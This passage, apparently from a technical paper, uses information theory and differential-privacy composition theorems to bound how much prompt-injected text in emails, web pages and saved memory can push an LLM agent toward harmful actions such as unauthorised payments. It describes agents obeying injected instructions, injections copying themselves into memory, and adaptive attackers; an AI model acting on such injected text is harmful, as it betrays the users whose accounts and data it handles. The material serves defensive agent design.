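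This is because $P$ and $Q$ share $1-d$ of their probability, and the relay's effect on that part is the same for both. Only the remaining $d$ can lead to different outcomes, and no two texts lead to outcomes more than $r$ apart. In the alert example, the two emails give label distributions at a distance of 0.4, and the second call has $r=0.7$. Their product, 0.28, is exactly the difference between 58% and 30%.

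The factors multiply over a chain. With $r=0.9$ at every step, 20 relays leave at most

$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

of the original distance. If the attacker fully controlled the first reply, the last relay's output could still differ from the baseline by 12 percentage points, which is far too much for an event with a baseline of one in a million. Getting the bound down to one in a million would take 132 relays.

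A relay that copies its input verbatim has $r=1$, because two different texts always produce two different outputs. Any number of such relays leaves the influence intact. Because $r$ is defined by the worst pair of texts, a language model can have an $r$ close to 1 even if it garbles most of what it reads. One text that reliably makes the model repeat an instruction is enough, as with Greshake and colleagues' injections that copied themselves into memory. Measuring how quickly ordinary emails fade over a series of summaries is therefore a poor way to estimate $r$.

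A designer can force $r$ down by having each relay ignore its input 10% of the time and write a fixed note instead. Any two rows then have at least 10% of their probability in common, so $r\le0.9$. But this also destroys legitimate messages, and only 12% of those would get through 20 such relays.

### Repeated looks at one input

Now suppose that several calls each read the email itself but don't see one another's replies. Once the email is fixed, the replies are independent. In this case, Kawamoto and colleagues' proof gives the exact overlap between two replies:

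$$I(U;Y_1,Y_2)=I(U;Y_1)+I(U;Y_2)-I(Y_1;Y_2).$$

The simple sum is now always a valid upper bound, and it is too high by the amount of information that the replies share.

After many looks, the sum becomes a very loose upper bound. In *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2022) studied repeated calls that apply the same channel to the same input. The sum of the individual amounts grows without limit, but the true total levels off because the replies can't reveal more about the input than there is to know. For a given input distribution, the limit is the entropy of the input, its average information content in bits. For capacity and min-capacity, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible inputs. Both limits count inputs that produce identical output probabilities as one input.

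In the channel from earlier, two emails lead to "pay" with probabilities 44% and 56%, and one call has a capacity of about 0.0104 bits. For 100 separate calls, the capacities sum to 1.04 bits, more than the 1 bit needed to identify one of two emails. The true total is about 0.6 bits. For 1,000 calls, the sum is 10.4 bits, but the true total is still below 1 bit.

Wu and colleagues also found that the gap between the total and its limit shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest *Chernoff information* between any two rows. Chernoff information measures how quickly one can tell from repeated samples which of two distributions they came from. For the 44% and 56% channel it is about 0.0105 bits, so the gap eventually halves roughly every 96 calls.

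Repetition can still be harmful. If the program pays when more than half of the 100 calls answer "pay", one email leads to payment about 10% of the time and the other about 87% of the time. The chance of a "pay" answer on each call differs by only 12 percentage points between the two emails, but the chance of payment differs by about 77.

The limit is also very high for ordinary text. If an attacker can choose 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 64, there are $64^{1000}$ possible emails and the limit is 6,000 bits. The limit is low only if some step reduces the email to one of a few values before the other calls see it. If the first call turns the email into one of eight categories, and the remaining 99 calls see only the category, their replies together carry at most 3 bits about the email.

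Min-capacity also obeys the sum bound for a shared input, a result that Kawamoto and colleagues credit to Espinoza and Smith's *Min-entropy as a resource* (2013). In one of Kawamoto and colleagues' examples, each look at a bit reports it correctly 90% of the time. One look has a min-capacity of 0.848 bits. The bound for two looks is therefore 1.696 bits, but their actual min-capacity is still 0.848 bits. The observer believes the two reports if they agree and has to guess at random if they disagree, so the chance of a correct guess stays at 90%. A third look raises that chance to 97.2%, because the observer can then go with the majority.

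The bound holds for min-capacity but not for min-entropy leakage under a fixed input distribution. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 90%. An observer who always guesses 1 is right 90% of the time. A single report of 0 only makes the two possibilities equally likely, so either look by itself leaks nothing. But two reports of 0 are enough to change the guess, which raises the observer's overall chance of being right to 97.2%, so the two looks together leak about 0.11 bits. A designer who measured influence on typical emails and added up the results could underestimate the total in the same way.

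### Separate inputs in parallel

Suppose the agent reads two different emails in two separate calls, and neither call sees the other's reply. The min-capacities now add exactly. Kawamoto and colleagues give this rule as

$$M(C_1\times C_2)=M(C_1)+M(C_2),$$

where $C_1\times C_2$ is the combined channel. The proof is short because the attacker can pick the best text for each reply separately:

$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}\max_{u_1,u_2}p(y_1\mid u_1)\,p(y_2\mid u_2)=\Big(\sum_{y_1}\max_{u_1}p(y_1\mid u_1)\Big)\Big(\sum_{y_2}\max_{u_2}p(y_2\mid u_2)\Big).$$

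The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two min-capacities, with no overlap to subtract. The limit on the total therefore rises with each new email, and fifty attacker emails in fifty separate calls can have fifty times the influence of one, measured in bits.

The same formula proves the sum bound for a shared input. Two calls that read the same email are a special case of two calls that read separate emails, where the attacker must send the same text in both. Restricting the attacker can't increase the maximum.

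For a particular distribution of inputs, Kawamoto and colleagues show that the min-entropy leakage lies within $\log_2(M^{\max}/M^{\min})$ of the sum of the separate leakages. Each pair of emails that can occur has a ratio, which is the probability the pair would have if the two emails were independent, divided by its actual probability. $M^{\max}$ and $M^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest of these ratios. If the emails are independent, both equal 1 and the leakages add exactly.

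The bounds require that every email possible in the first call can arrive with every email possible in the second. An attacker who writes both emails can break this condition by always sending matching texts. The rule for min-capacity doesn't need the condition because it already allows for the worst pair of emails.

Bounds for a known distribution can be much tighter. In another of Kawamoto and colleagues' examples, ten copies of a channel read an input with three possible values, one of which occurs only 1% of the time. The true leakage is 0.13 bits. Ignoring the rare value and correcting for the error gives a bound of 0.74 bits, while adding up the ten min-capacities gives 4.11 bits. The tighter bound depends on the value being rare, but an attacker can send a rare value every time.

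### When earlier replies shape later calls

In wiring B of the inbox assistant, every call after the first reads both the email and the earlier replies. A reply can also determine what the program does next. For example, if the first call classifies the email as an invoice, the program may ask for an account number, but if it classifies the email as a newsletter, the program asks a different question. Information theorists call this *adaptive composition*.

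The sum rule still works if we measure each call under the worst possible history. Let $k_i$ be the largest capacity that call $i$ can have, over all the replies that might come before it. Then

$$I(U;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(U;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i.$$

The equality is the chain rule. Each term is an average over possible histories. Earlier replies change the probabilities of the attacker's texts, but capacity is the maximum over all such probabilities, so the value being averaged is at most $k_i$ for every history. The bound holds for every way of choosing the email, so it also bounds the capacity of the whole run.

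Min-capacity needs a different proof because min-entropy has no exact chain rule, as Skórski notes in *Strong Chain Rules for Min-Entropy under Few Bits Spoiled* (2017). Issa and colleagues got around this by using the worst possible value of the first output to define the leakage of a second output given the first. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) extends the result to any number of steps. If call $i$ has a min-capacity of at most $k_i$ bits after every possible history, the whole run has a min-capacity of at most $\sum_i k_i$ bits.

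The proof starts with the sum that defines min-capacity, taken over whole sequences of replies:

$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\max_u\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid u,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Letting the attacker pick a different text for each factor can only increase this. The sum over the last reply is then at most $2^{k_n}$, whatever the earlier replies were. We can pull out that factor and repeat the step for each earlier call, which bounds the whole sum by $2^{k_1+\dots+k_n}$.

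Esposito and colleagues' paper is about adaptive data analysis, which has much the same structure. Analysts run one test on a dataset, look at the result, and then choose the next test to run on the same data. A rule for that setting has to let each step depend on both the original data and all earlier results, as each call does when the email stays in context. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) proves a similar sum rule for a related measure, again for an adversary who sees every intermediate output.

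Over the 100 calls of wiring B, the sum quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each call has a min-capacity of 0.01 bits, the total is at most 1 bit, and the bound on total variation is $2^1-1=1$. This doesn't rule out the payment going from nearly impossible to certain. With 0.001 bits per call, the probability of the payment can rise by at most about 7 percentage points. Limiting the rise to one in a million would require a min-capacity of about $1.4\times10^{-8}$ bits per call.

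The sum is more useful against harms that need many bits. Esposito and colleagues prove that if two quantities would satisfy some relation with probability at most $\beta$ when independent, then a channel between them with a min-capacity of $M$ bits raises that probability to at most $2^M\beta$. Suppose the harm is a payment to an eight-digit account number that a bank assigned at random and that appears only in the attacker's email. A run that ignored the email would produce that number with probability one in 100 million. If the whole run has a min-capacity of 10 bits, the probability is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in 100,000. This protection disappears if the attacker's account is already in the user's contact list, because one bit may then be enough to select it.

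It also disappears if the run has enough calls. An eight-digit number contains about 26.6 bits, so a program can reconstruct it from 27 yes-or-no answers, even though each reveals only 1 bit. Here the sum is almost exact because each answer adds new information.

The sum is loose when the calls repeat each other, as in the AND program, or when the input or the final result has few possible values. If all 100 calls lead to one decision between "pay" and "don't pay", that decision has a capacity of at most 1 bit, even if the sum for the calls is 1,000 bits.

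The sum can also be loose because of the worst-history rule. Suppose a call normally returns "yes" or "no" but returns an account number if an earlier call has classified the email as an invoice. The sum must count 26.6 bits for that call. If nothing the attacker wrote could make more than 1% of runs take the invoice branch, the average in the chain rule would count only about 1.3 bits. But an attacker can usually make an email look like an invoice, and then 26.6 bits is the right figure.

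An exact calculation would avoid these problems. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) shows how to find the maximum leakage over a fixed number of steps when an adversary chooses the actions. The method works backwards from the last step, calculating the best remaining strategy at each point. This is practical for a small system with a known table of probabilities, but a language model has far too many possible contexts and replies for anyone to write down such a table.

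Américo and colleagues warn that replacing components with safer ones can increase the total leakage, so a designer without exact totals can't assume that such replacements will reduce a run's influence. For example, a program might pass a yes-or-no fact from an email to one of two components, chosen by a hidden coin toss. One repeats the fact and the other reverses it. Each has a capacity of 1 bit, but the combined output is random and has a capacity of zero. Suppose a designer then replaces the reversing component with one that ignores the email and answers at random. The new component is safer on its own because its capacity is zero, but the combined output now matches the fact 75% of the time, and its capacity rises to about 0.19 bits.

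## What context, memory and an adaptive attacker do to the total

An agent's designer decides what each call reads, and that determines which composition rule applies. The same per-call budget can therefore lead to very different totals.

### Which rule applies to which design

In wiring A of the inbox example, only one call reads the attacker's email. The email, that call's reply and the rest of the run form a cascade, so the attacker has at most as much influence on the whole run as on that one call, however often later calls read its reply.

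In wiring B, every call reads the email again, so the per-call budgets add up. The table shows the totals for a per-call budget of 0.01 bits of min-capacity and sessions of 100 calls.

| Where the email goes | Rule | Bound on the total (bits) | Largest possible rise in the probability of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call reads it, then the program drops it (wiring A) | Cascade | 0.01 | 0.7 percentage points |
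| Ten calls read it, then the program drops it | Sum for ten calls, then cascade | 0.1 | 7 percentage points |
| All 100 calls read it (wiring B) | Sum | 1 | No limit |
| All 100 calls read it, and so do all calls in five later sessions | Sum | 6 | No limit |
| One call reads it, and five later sessions read only its reply | Cascade | 0.01 | 0.7 percentage points |

Overlap between the calls can make the true influence in wiring B much smaller than the sum. But an attacker can put separate instructions for separate steps into one email, so a designer can't rely on overlap to keep the influence small.

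Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that text kept in context gives the attacker a new chance at every decision. When they tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo, attacks in runs with four rounds of tool use succeeded 61% of the time if the injection arrived in the first round, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. The pattern fits their argument, but the number of exposures is probably not the only cause. An agent that obeys an injection usually makes an extra tool call, so successful attacks tend to lengthen the run. Grouping runs by length therefore exaggerates the advantage of early injections.

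The bound for wiring A holds only if nothing except the returned value depends on the email. If the call that reads the email can also use tools, it might save a file that a later call opens, so the designer has to count its tool requests as part of its output. If call 60 searches the mailbox and retrieves the same email, that second exposure doubles the bound. Each further email from the attacker adds another exposure.

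A program can also avoid exposures. Costa and colleagues describe a design in which the program stores each tool result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents. This works only for tasks where the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contain. Other tasks require some information from the contents, and Costa and colleagues give two ways to get it. An "inspect" tool expands the variable, which puts the text into the history, so the rest of the run follows wiring B. Alternatively, a *quarantined model* with no tools reads the text and returns only a restricted answer, as in wiring A.

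### Memory extends the sum

If an agent saves an attacker's text to memory, each call that reads it in a later session is another exposure. At 0.01 bits per call, an assistant that loads the saved email at the start of every day and makes 100 calls a day adds 1 bit to the bound each day. The sum has no fixed endpoint, because nobody knows when the agent will retrieve the email for the last time.

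If the agent saves only a reply that a call wrote within its budget, and not the email itself, that reply can influence a thousand later sessions without raising the bound. This doesn't make summaries safe in general. When an injection copies itself into the agent's notes, its whole text passes through the call that writes them, so that call can't have had a small budget.

Accounting for memory is harder than accounting for a single run. In a scenario from Cai and colleagues, an attacker gets an agent to store a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4 the user asks for an operations report, and a new session retrieves the forecast and writes it into the report. A tracker that covers only the second session would record an ordinary retrieval from memory and could not link the forecast to its source. Cai and colleagues' system therefore saves its labels with each note and restores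 them when the agent retrieves the note. A budget also has to carry over between sessions, because a counter that resets each day would miss most of the exposures.

### Information cannot grow, but its consequences can

In an attack on an agent, a single sentence in an email can set off dozens of tool calls and end in a large payment. The sentence's influence seems to grow along the way, which may appear to conflict with the cascade rule.

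Suppose the first call reads the email and returns either "invoice" or "newsletter". For an invoice, the program looks up the supplier, fills in a form, pays the bill and notifies the accountant. For a newsletter, it archives the message. The logs of the two runs could differ in every line after the first reply. But someone who read the whole log would learn only how the first call classified the email, which is at most 1 bit of information, however long the log is.

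The log is therefore a poor guide to how much influence the attacker had. Wen and colleagues count any change to the sequence of actions or observations caused by an indirect prompt injection as a sign that the injection occurred. Their definition shows whether the attacker had any influence, but not how much, because one changed word and a complete takeover can produce equally different logs.

The importance of the outcome grows. A min-capacity of 0.01 bits lets the attacker raise the probability of the invoice branch by at most 0.7 percentage points. This adds at most 7 cents to the expected loss if the branch can pay out \$10, and at most \$70 if it can pay out \$10,000.

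An attacker can influence the decisive bit without injecting an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes an agent that reviews research papers. A sentence in one submission claims that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent writes an overly favourable review. The agent has followed no injected command and used no forbidden tool. If the review ends in "accept" or "reject", the sentence has influenced only one bit, but that bit decides what happens to the paper.

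A change that looks small can also be large in total variation distance. For example, an assistant's summary might always say "settle the account" if the attacker's email arrived and "pay the account" otherwise. The total variation distance between the two summaries is then already 1, the largest possible, because anyone who sees the summary can tell whether the attacker's email arrived. If a later call handles "settle" differently from "pay", that difference comes from influence already present in the summary.

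After the last exposure, the total variation distance between the attacked and baseline runs can't increase, provided the comparison covers everything that later steps depend on. If testers find that it does increase, the agent has read the attacker's text again.

### Choosing what to read next

When an agent browses the web or searches a mailbox, an early reply can decide what it reads next, and the attacker may have written that text too. If so, the cascade no longer starts from the email alone.

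Suppose the attacker's email contains a link to a page that the attacker controls. The first call may only return "open the link" or "skip it", and its budget is 0.01 bits. The assistant would open the same link 30% of the time if the message around it were dull. The attacker's wording can raise this to at most 30.7%. In the worst case, the call that reads the page always follows the page's instructions and makes the payment. The payment then happens in up to 30.7% of runs, compared with one in a million if the page were harmless.

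The budget on the first call still holds, because the email's wording accounts for at most 0.7 percentage points of the risk when the page is fixed. The rest comes from the page, which has its own exposure and, in this example, no budget. To bound the attacker's total influence, a designer has to replace all of the attacker's texts in the baseline run, including those the agent would find only by following a link.

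The sum rule handles this case because it takes each call's worst case over all possible histories, including those where the agent has opened a hostile page. Each call's budget has to cover all the untrusted text in its context together, because separate limits on each document allow more total influence. If each of two documents can move the probability of an event by 0.7 percentage points with the other held fixed, the two together can move it by up to 1.4.

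New texts can also lead to more new texts. As a simple model, suppose that every attacker page leads the agent to read $r$ further attacker pages on average. Starting from one email, the expected number of attacker texts is

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}\quad\text{for } r<1.$$

With $r=0.5$ the agent reads two attacker texts on average, and with $r=0.9$ it reads ten. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing as long as the run continues. A program that reads each text in a separate call and then drops it still adds one budget to the total for each text, so it needs a limit on how many untrusted texts a run may open.

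### An attacker who writes back

Attackers can often see part of what an assistant does, such as replying to an email, accepting a meeting or fetching an image from their server. They can use what they learn to write the next email.

*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) shows how such feedback helps, using a channel that loses each bit with probability 20%. The receiver can tell that a bit is missing but not what it was. Without feedback, the sender has to add enough redundancy for the message to survive the losses. A sender who learns which bits arrived can resend the others, so a three-bit message takes 3.75 transmissions on average. The capacity is 0.8 bits per use in both cases, and feedback only makes it easier to reach.

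Feedback never raises the capacity of a memoryless channel, but it can raise the capacity of a channel whose behaviour depends on earlier inputs and outputs, such as an agent with a growing context. A designer therefore can't assume that a bound calculated for prewritten emails also holds when the attacker can read the agent's replies before writing the next email.

We can analyse this case by treating the attacker's whole *strategy* as the input. A strategy is a rule, fixed before the run, that gives the attacker's next text for every possible history of replies. *Formal approaches to information hiding* calls the parts of such a rule "reaction functions". Once the strategy is fixed, the attacker makes no further choices, so results about an input chosen at the start apply again.

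With two possible texts and two possible replies per round, ten rounds allow $2^{10}$ sequences of texts but $2^{1023}$ strategies. A limit based on the number of possible inputs therefore rises from 10 bits to 1,023 bits and becomes useless. A limit based on outputs still works, because ten yes-or-no replies can't carry more than 10 bits.

The sum of the per-call budgets also remains valid. Its proof for min-capacity already allowed the attacker to choose a different text for each call after the earlier replies were fixed, and an attacker who writes back can do no more than that. But the number of exposures changes. If the attacker sends 100 emails during the run, wiring A has 100 exposures and the same 1-bit bound that wiring B had for a single email.

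How fast the total can grow depends on the program as well as the model. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, information flow grows either logarithmically or linearly with time. For example, a program that lets outside text trigger at most one escalation in a 100-step run has 101 possible histories, so the attacker controls about 6.7 bits. If outside text can instead make a yes-or-no choice at every step, the attacker controls 100 bits. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that samples its replies, but a designer can still build the surrounding program so that hostile text can trigger only a few changes.

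### Directed information

The mutual information between everything an attacker wrote and everything an assistant replied in a logged exchange can overstate the attacker's influence, because it also counts the assistant's influence on the attacker. If the attacker quotes each reply in the next email, the mutual information can be high even when the assistant ignores everything the attacker writes.

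*Information Flow in Interactive Systems* (Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, 2010) studies systems where inputs and outputs alternate in this way. The usual fixed table of output probabilities for each input can't describe such systems, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* shows with an online shop. The seller offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and then either a poor or a rich buyer takes it. The offers are public, and the buyer's identity is the secret input. Suppose the poor buyer takes two thirds of the cheap offers and one third of the expensive ones. Then, given that the buyer is poor, the probability that the offer was cheap is 2/3. If the poor buyer starts taking only one sixth of the expensive offers, that probability rises to 4/5, although the seller has changed nothing.

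A table estimated from an assistant's logs has the same defect, because it depends partly on how the attackers behaved. The probabilities of each reply given everything that came before it stay the same when attackers change their behavior.

*Directed information* measures the flow in one direction by respecting the order of events. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s and its present definition to James Massey in 1990. Write $U_i$ for the attacker's text in round $i$, $Y_i$ for the reply to it, and $U^i$ and $Y^i$ for all the texts and replies up to that round. The directed information from the attacker to the assistant over $n$ rounds is

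$$I(U^n\to Y^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U^i;Y_i\mid Y^{i-1}).$$

The chain rule for ordinary mutual information has $U^n$ in place of $U^i$. It therefore compares each reply with all of the attacker's texts, including those the attacker had not yet written. A later text can't have caused an earlier reply, but it can match one because the attacker had read it. Massey showed that the difference is exactly the information that flows back:

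$$I(U^n;Y^n)=I(U^n\to Y^n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U_i;Y^{i-1}\mid U^{i-1}).$$

Suppose an attacker and an assistant exchange two rounds of email. The attacker always opens with the same email, and the assistant signs its first reply "Regards" or "Thanks" with equal probability. The attacker's second email contains one of those two words. In one version, the assistant ignores this email and picks its second sign-off at random. In the other, it signs off with the attacker's word.

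| Assistant in round 2 | Attacker in round 2 | Mutual information | Attacker to assistant | Assistant to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the email | Copies the first sign-off | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Obeys the email | Picks a word at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Obeys the email | Copies the first sign-off | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Mutual information is 1 bit in every case, so it can't show whether the assistant follows the attacker. Directed information correctly gives zero for the assistant that ignores the email and 1 bit for the one that obeys a random choice.

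But directed information is also zero when an obedient assistant meets an attacker who only copies. Anyone who has seen the first sign-off can predict the attacker's word, so the second reply reveals nothing new about what the attacker wrote. The assistant is still completely under the attacker's control. Directed information could therefore be zero in a log of harmless correspondence even if the assistant would obey the first hostile email.

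Taking the maximum over all the ways the attacker could respond to the replies fixes this:

$$C_n=\max_{\{p(u_i\mid u^{i-1},\,y^{i-1})\}} I(U^n\to Y^n).$$

The maximum is zero for the assistant that ignores the second email and 1 bit for the one that obeys it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* measures the capacity of an interactive system as this maximum divided by the number of rounds. The paper leaves out the information that flows back because that depends on how the outside party reacts, which is not a property of the system.

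Directed information is hard to calculate for long exchanges because, as Tsur and colleagues explain, it requires averaging over whole sequences in which each step may depend on a long history. They survey methods that estimate it from samples and mention a proposal to use it to measure how context influences the text a language model generates. Such estimates could help compare assistants, but they apply only to the attackers in the sample.

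A designer who already has per-call budgets can bound $C_n$ without estimating anything. As with ordinary mutual information, $C_n$ is at most the sum of each call's largest capacity over all histories, however the attacker responds.

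## Differential privacy's composition theorems applied to injected text

Under the sum rule for min-capacity, the bound on an attacker's influence grows in proportion to the number of exposures. Differential privacy has a similar rule, and tighter ones under which the bound grows roughly with the square root of that number. Researchers proved these results to protect people's data, so applying them to injected text first requires deciding what takes the place of a person's record.

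### Neighbouring contexts

A differential privacy guarantee compares two *neighbouring* databases, which usually differ in one person's record. For an agent, the neighbours are the context with the attacker's text and the baseline context, which has a harmless placeholder instead. The parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how much the attacker's text can change the probabilities of the model's replies.

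*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) defines neighbours in nearly this way. Its two contexts differ only in one labelled group of tokens, and placeholder characters replace the missing tokens so that the length reveals nothing about them. The method is mainly meant to stop readers of a paraphrased document from recovering private details, but the paper notes that the same kind of bound also weakens injected instructions.

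The designer should make the unit of change the attacker's whole text, however long it is. If neighbours differ in only one token, the bound for a whole email has to be built up by changing one token at a time, and $\varepsilon$ grows with each change. At 0.1 per token, a 200-token email gets a total of 20, when a total of 13.8 already allows a one-in-a-million event to become certain.

### Basic composition

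Under *basic composition*, $k$ exposures with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give the whole run a total of $k\varepsilon$ and $k\delta$. When $\delta=0$, the proof is short because the probability of a sequence of replies is a product with one factor per call. Write $u$ for the attacker's text and $u_0$ for the placeholder. Then

$$\frac{\Pr[y_1,\dots,y_k\mid u]}{\Pr[y_1,\dots,y_k\mid u_0]}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\Pr[y_i\mid u,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}]}{\Pr[y_i\mid u_0,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}]}\le e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

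Suppose every call that reads the attacker's email has $\varepsilon=0.1$. In wiring A, only one call reads it, so the payment becomes at most $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$ times as likely, and its probability stays below 1.2 in a million. In wiring B, all 100 calls read it, so the total $\varepsilon$ is 10. The payment can then become up to $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely, and its probability can rise to about 2.2%.

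The per-call deltas need the same attention. A $\delta$ of one in ten million is a tenth of a one-in-a-million baseline, but over 100 exposures it adds up to one in 100,000, ten times the baseline. In wiring B, each call's $\delta$ has to stay below one in 100 million just to keep the total addition smaller than the baseline.

### Advanced composition

Smith (2025, *Lecture 10*) notes that $k\varepsilon$ is the lowest total anyone can prove in general without a $\delta$. A small $\delta$ allows a much lower total, because a run very rarely reaches the full ratio in every call.

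To see why, suppose each call that reads the email returns only "heads" or "tails". The probability of heads is 47.5% in the baseline run and 52.5% with the attacker's email, so each call has $\varepsilon=0.1$. Each head multiplies the ratio for the run by $e^{0.1}$, and each tail divides it by $e^{0.1}$. The ratio reaches $e^{10}$ only if all 100 calls return heads, which happens about once in $10^{28}$ attacked runs. Most of the heads and tails usually cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio averages about 0.5 across attacked runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.

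Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, turned this cancellation into a general theorem. For any $\delta'>0$, a run with $k$ exposures has a total delta of $k\delta+\delta'$ and a total epsilon of

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^\varepsilon-1).$$

The last term bounds the average drift of the logarithm, which is only about $\varepsilon^2$ per call. The square-root term accounts for random variation around that average. It comes from Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded steps can stray from its expected value, even if each step depends on the earlier ones.

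With 100 exposures at an epsilon of 0.1 each and $\delta'$ set to one in a million, the total epsilon is $5.26+1.05\approx6.31$. The probability of the payment is then at most about 0.055%. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter bound by replacing $e^\varepsilon-1$ with $(e^\varepsilon-1)/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. This lowers the total epsilon to 5.76 and the maximum probability to about 0.032%.

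The designer can choose $\delta'$ after the run, because it is part of the calculation and doesn't affect the assistant. A larger $\delta'$ sometimes gives a tighter bound. With $\delta'$ at 30 in a million, the sharper formula limits the probability of the payment to about 190 in a million, because the drop in $\varepsilon'$ outweighs the larger delta.

Advanced composition needs a bound in both directions, even if the designer worries only about harmful events becoming likelier. Suppose the baseline run gives a certain reply 9.5% of the time and the attacker's email makes the model never give it. The other replies can each become at most $e^{0.1}$ times likelier, but every attacked call can contribute that full factor, with no calls lowering the ratio to offset it. After 100 calls, the ratio of attacked to baseline probability is $e^{10}$ for every attacked run.

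For short runs, basic composition gives a tighter bound. With ten exposures at an epsilon of 0.1 each, the total epsilon is 1 and the probability of payment is at most 2.7 in a million. Dwork and colleagues' formula gives a total epsilon of 1.77, and with the extra delta the limit is 6.9 in a million. Their formula gives a smaller epsilon only from 35 exposures onward.

No rule can give a tighter bound than the basic one at ten exposures. In the coin example, ten heads in a row occur in about 0.06% of baseline runs. A program that pays in one out of every 585 runs with ten heads therefore pays in one in a million baseline runs. The attacker's email makes the payment exactly $e$ times as likely, which is the most the basic bound allows. The same construction works for up to 18 exposures.

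### Rényi composition

*Rényi divergence* is another way to measure the distance between the attacked and baseline distributions, $P$ and $Q$. At order $\alpha>1$ it is

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Higher orders give more weight to replies that the attacker's text makes much more likely. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) explains that the budgets of successive calls add at each order. A total of $r$ at order $\alpha$ gives an ordinary guarantee with epsilon equal to $r+\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$, for any $\delta$. The designer can track several orders and use whichever gives the smallest epsilon.

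A call with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 0$ has a Rényi divergence of at most $\alpha\varepsilon^2/2$ at order $\alpha$. For 100 exposures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these bounds add up to $0.5\alpha$. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the best order is about 6.3 and gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 5.76, the same as the sharper advanced composition formula.

For a harmful event with a known baseline probability $p$, the conversion to epsilon and delta is an unnecessary loss. Hölder's inequality limits the event's probability in the attacked run directly:

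$$P(S)\le\left(e^{D_\alpha(P\|Q)}\,p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

If the total divergence is at most $\rho\alpha$ and $\rho<\ln(1/p)$, choosing the best order gives

$$P(S)\le\exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}-\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right).$$

In wiring B, $\rho=100\times0.1^2/2=0.5$, and the bound is about 116 in a million.

We can also calculate an exact answer when every call has the same $\varepsilon$. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses an earlier theorem showing that a call with a given $\varepsilon$ is never worse than the biased coin, because anyone could reproduce the call's replies by flipping that coin and processing the result. The worst possible program therefore pays when the number of heads is unusually high. With 100 exposures, the email can raise the probability of payment to 81 in a million.

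| Rule, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ per exposure | Highest probability of payment after 10 exposures (per million runs) | After 100 exposures (per million runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Advanced composition, Dwork and colleagues | 6.9 | 550 |
| Advanced composition, Whitehouse and colleagues | 6.5 | 317 |
| Rényi composition with the known baseline | 5.0 | 116 |
| Exact worst case | 2.7 | 81 |

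Both advanced bounds use a $\delta'$ of one in a million. All five figures in the last column describe the same assistant, so the difference between 2.2% and 0.008% comes entirely from how each was calculated.

Tighter composition bounds help less when the target is strict. To keep the probability of the payment below two in a million over 100 exposures, basic composition requires a per-call $\varepsilon$ of 0.0069, while the Rényi bound allows about 0.013. In wiring A, only one call reads the email, so that call can have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69. Switching to the Rényi bound therefore nearly doubles the allowed $\varepsilon$, while reading the email once instead of 100 times raises it about 50-fold from there.

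### Several attacker documents

If the attacker wrote $m$ documents in one context and the guarantee covers each document separately, the epsilons add again, a result called *group privacy*. The proof replaces the attacker's documents with placeholders one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an event by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus an additive $\delta$, so the total factor is at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. The total delta is slightly more than $m\delta$ because each step also multiplies the delta accumulated so far by $e^\varepsilon$. For five documents with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, it is about $6.2\delta$.

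Group privacy multiplies each call's epsilon by the number of attacker emails in its context, before composition over calls. With two attacker emails in every context of wiring B, the per-call epsilon becomes 0.2. Basic composition then gives a total epsilon of 20, which no longer limits the probability of the payment, while the Rényi bound still limits it to about 0.5%. With five emails, even the Rényi bound is nearly useless.

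Group privacy also has no square-root version. Suppose an attacker sends 100 emails, each with a separate budget of 0.1. If 100 calls read one email each, advanced composition applies and the total is 5.76. If a single call reads all 100, the budgets add up to 10, and the guarantee for that call is only a factor of $e^{10}$. This is another reason for a call's budget to cover all the untrusted text in its context as one unit.

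### An adversary who chooses every input

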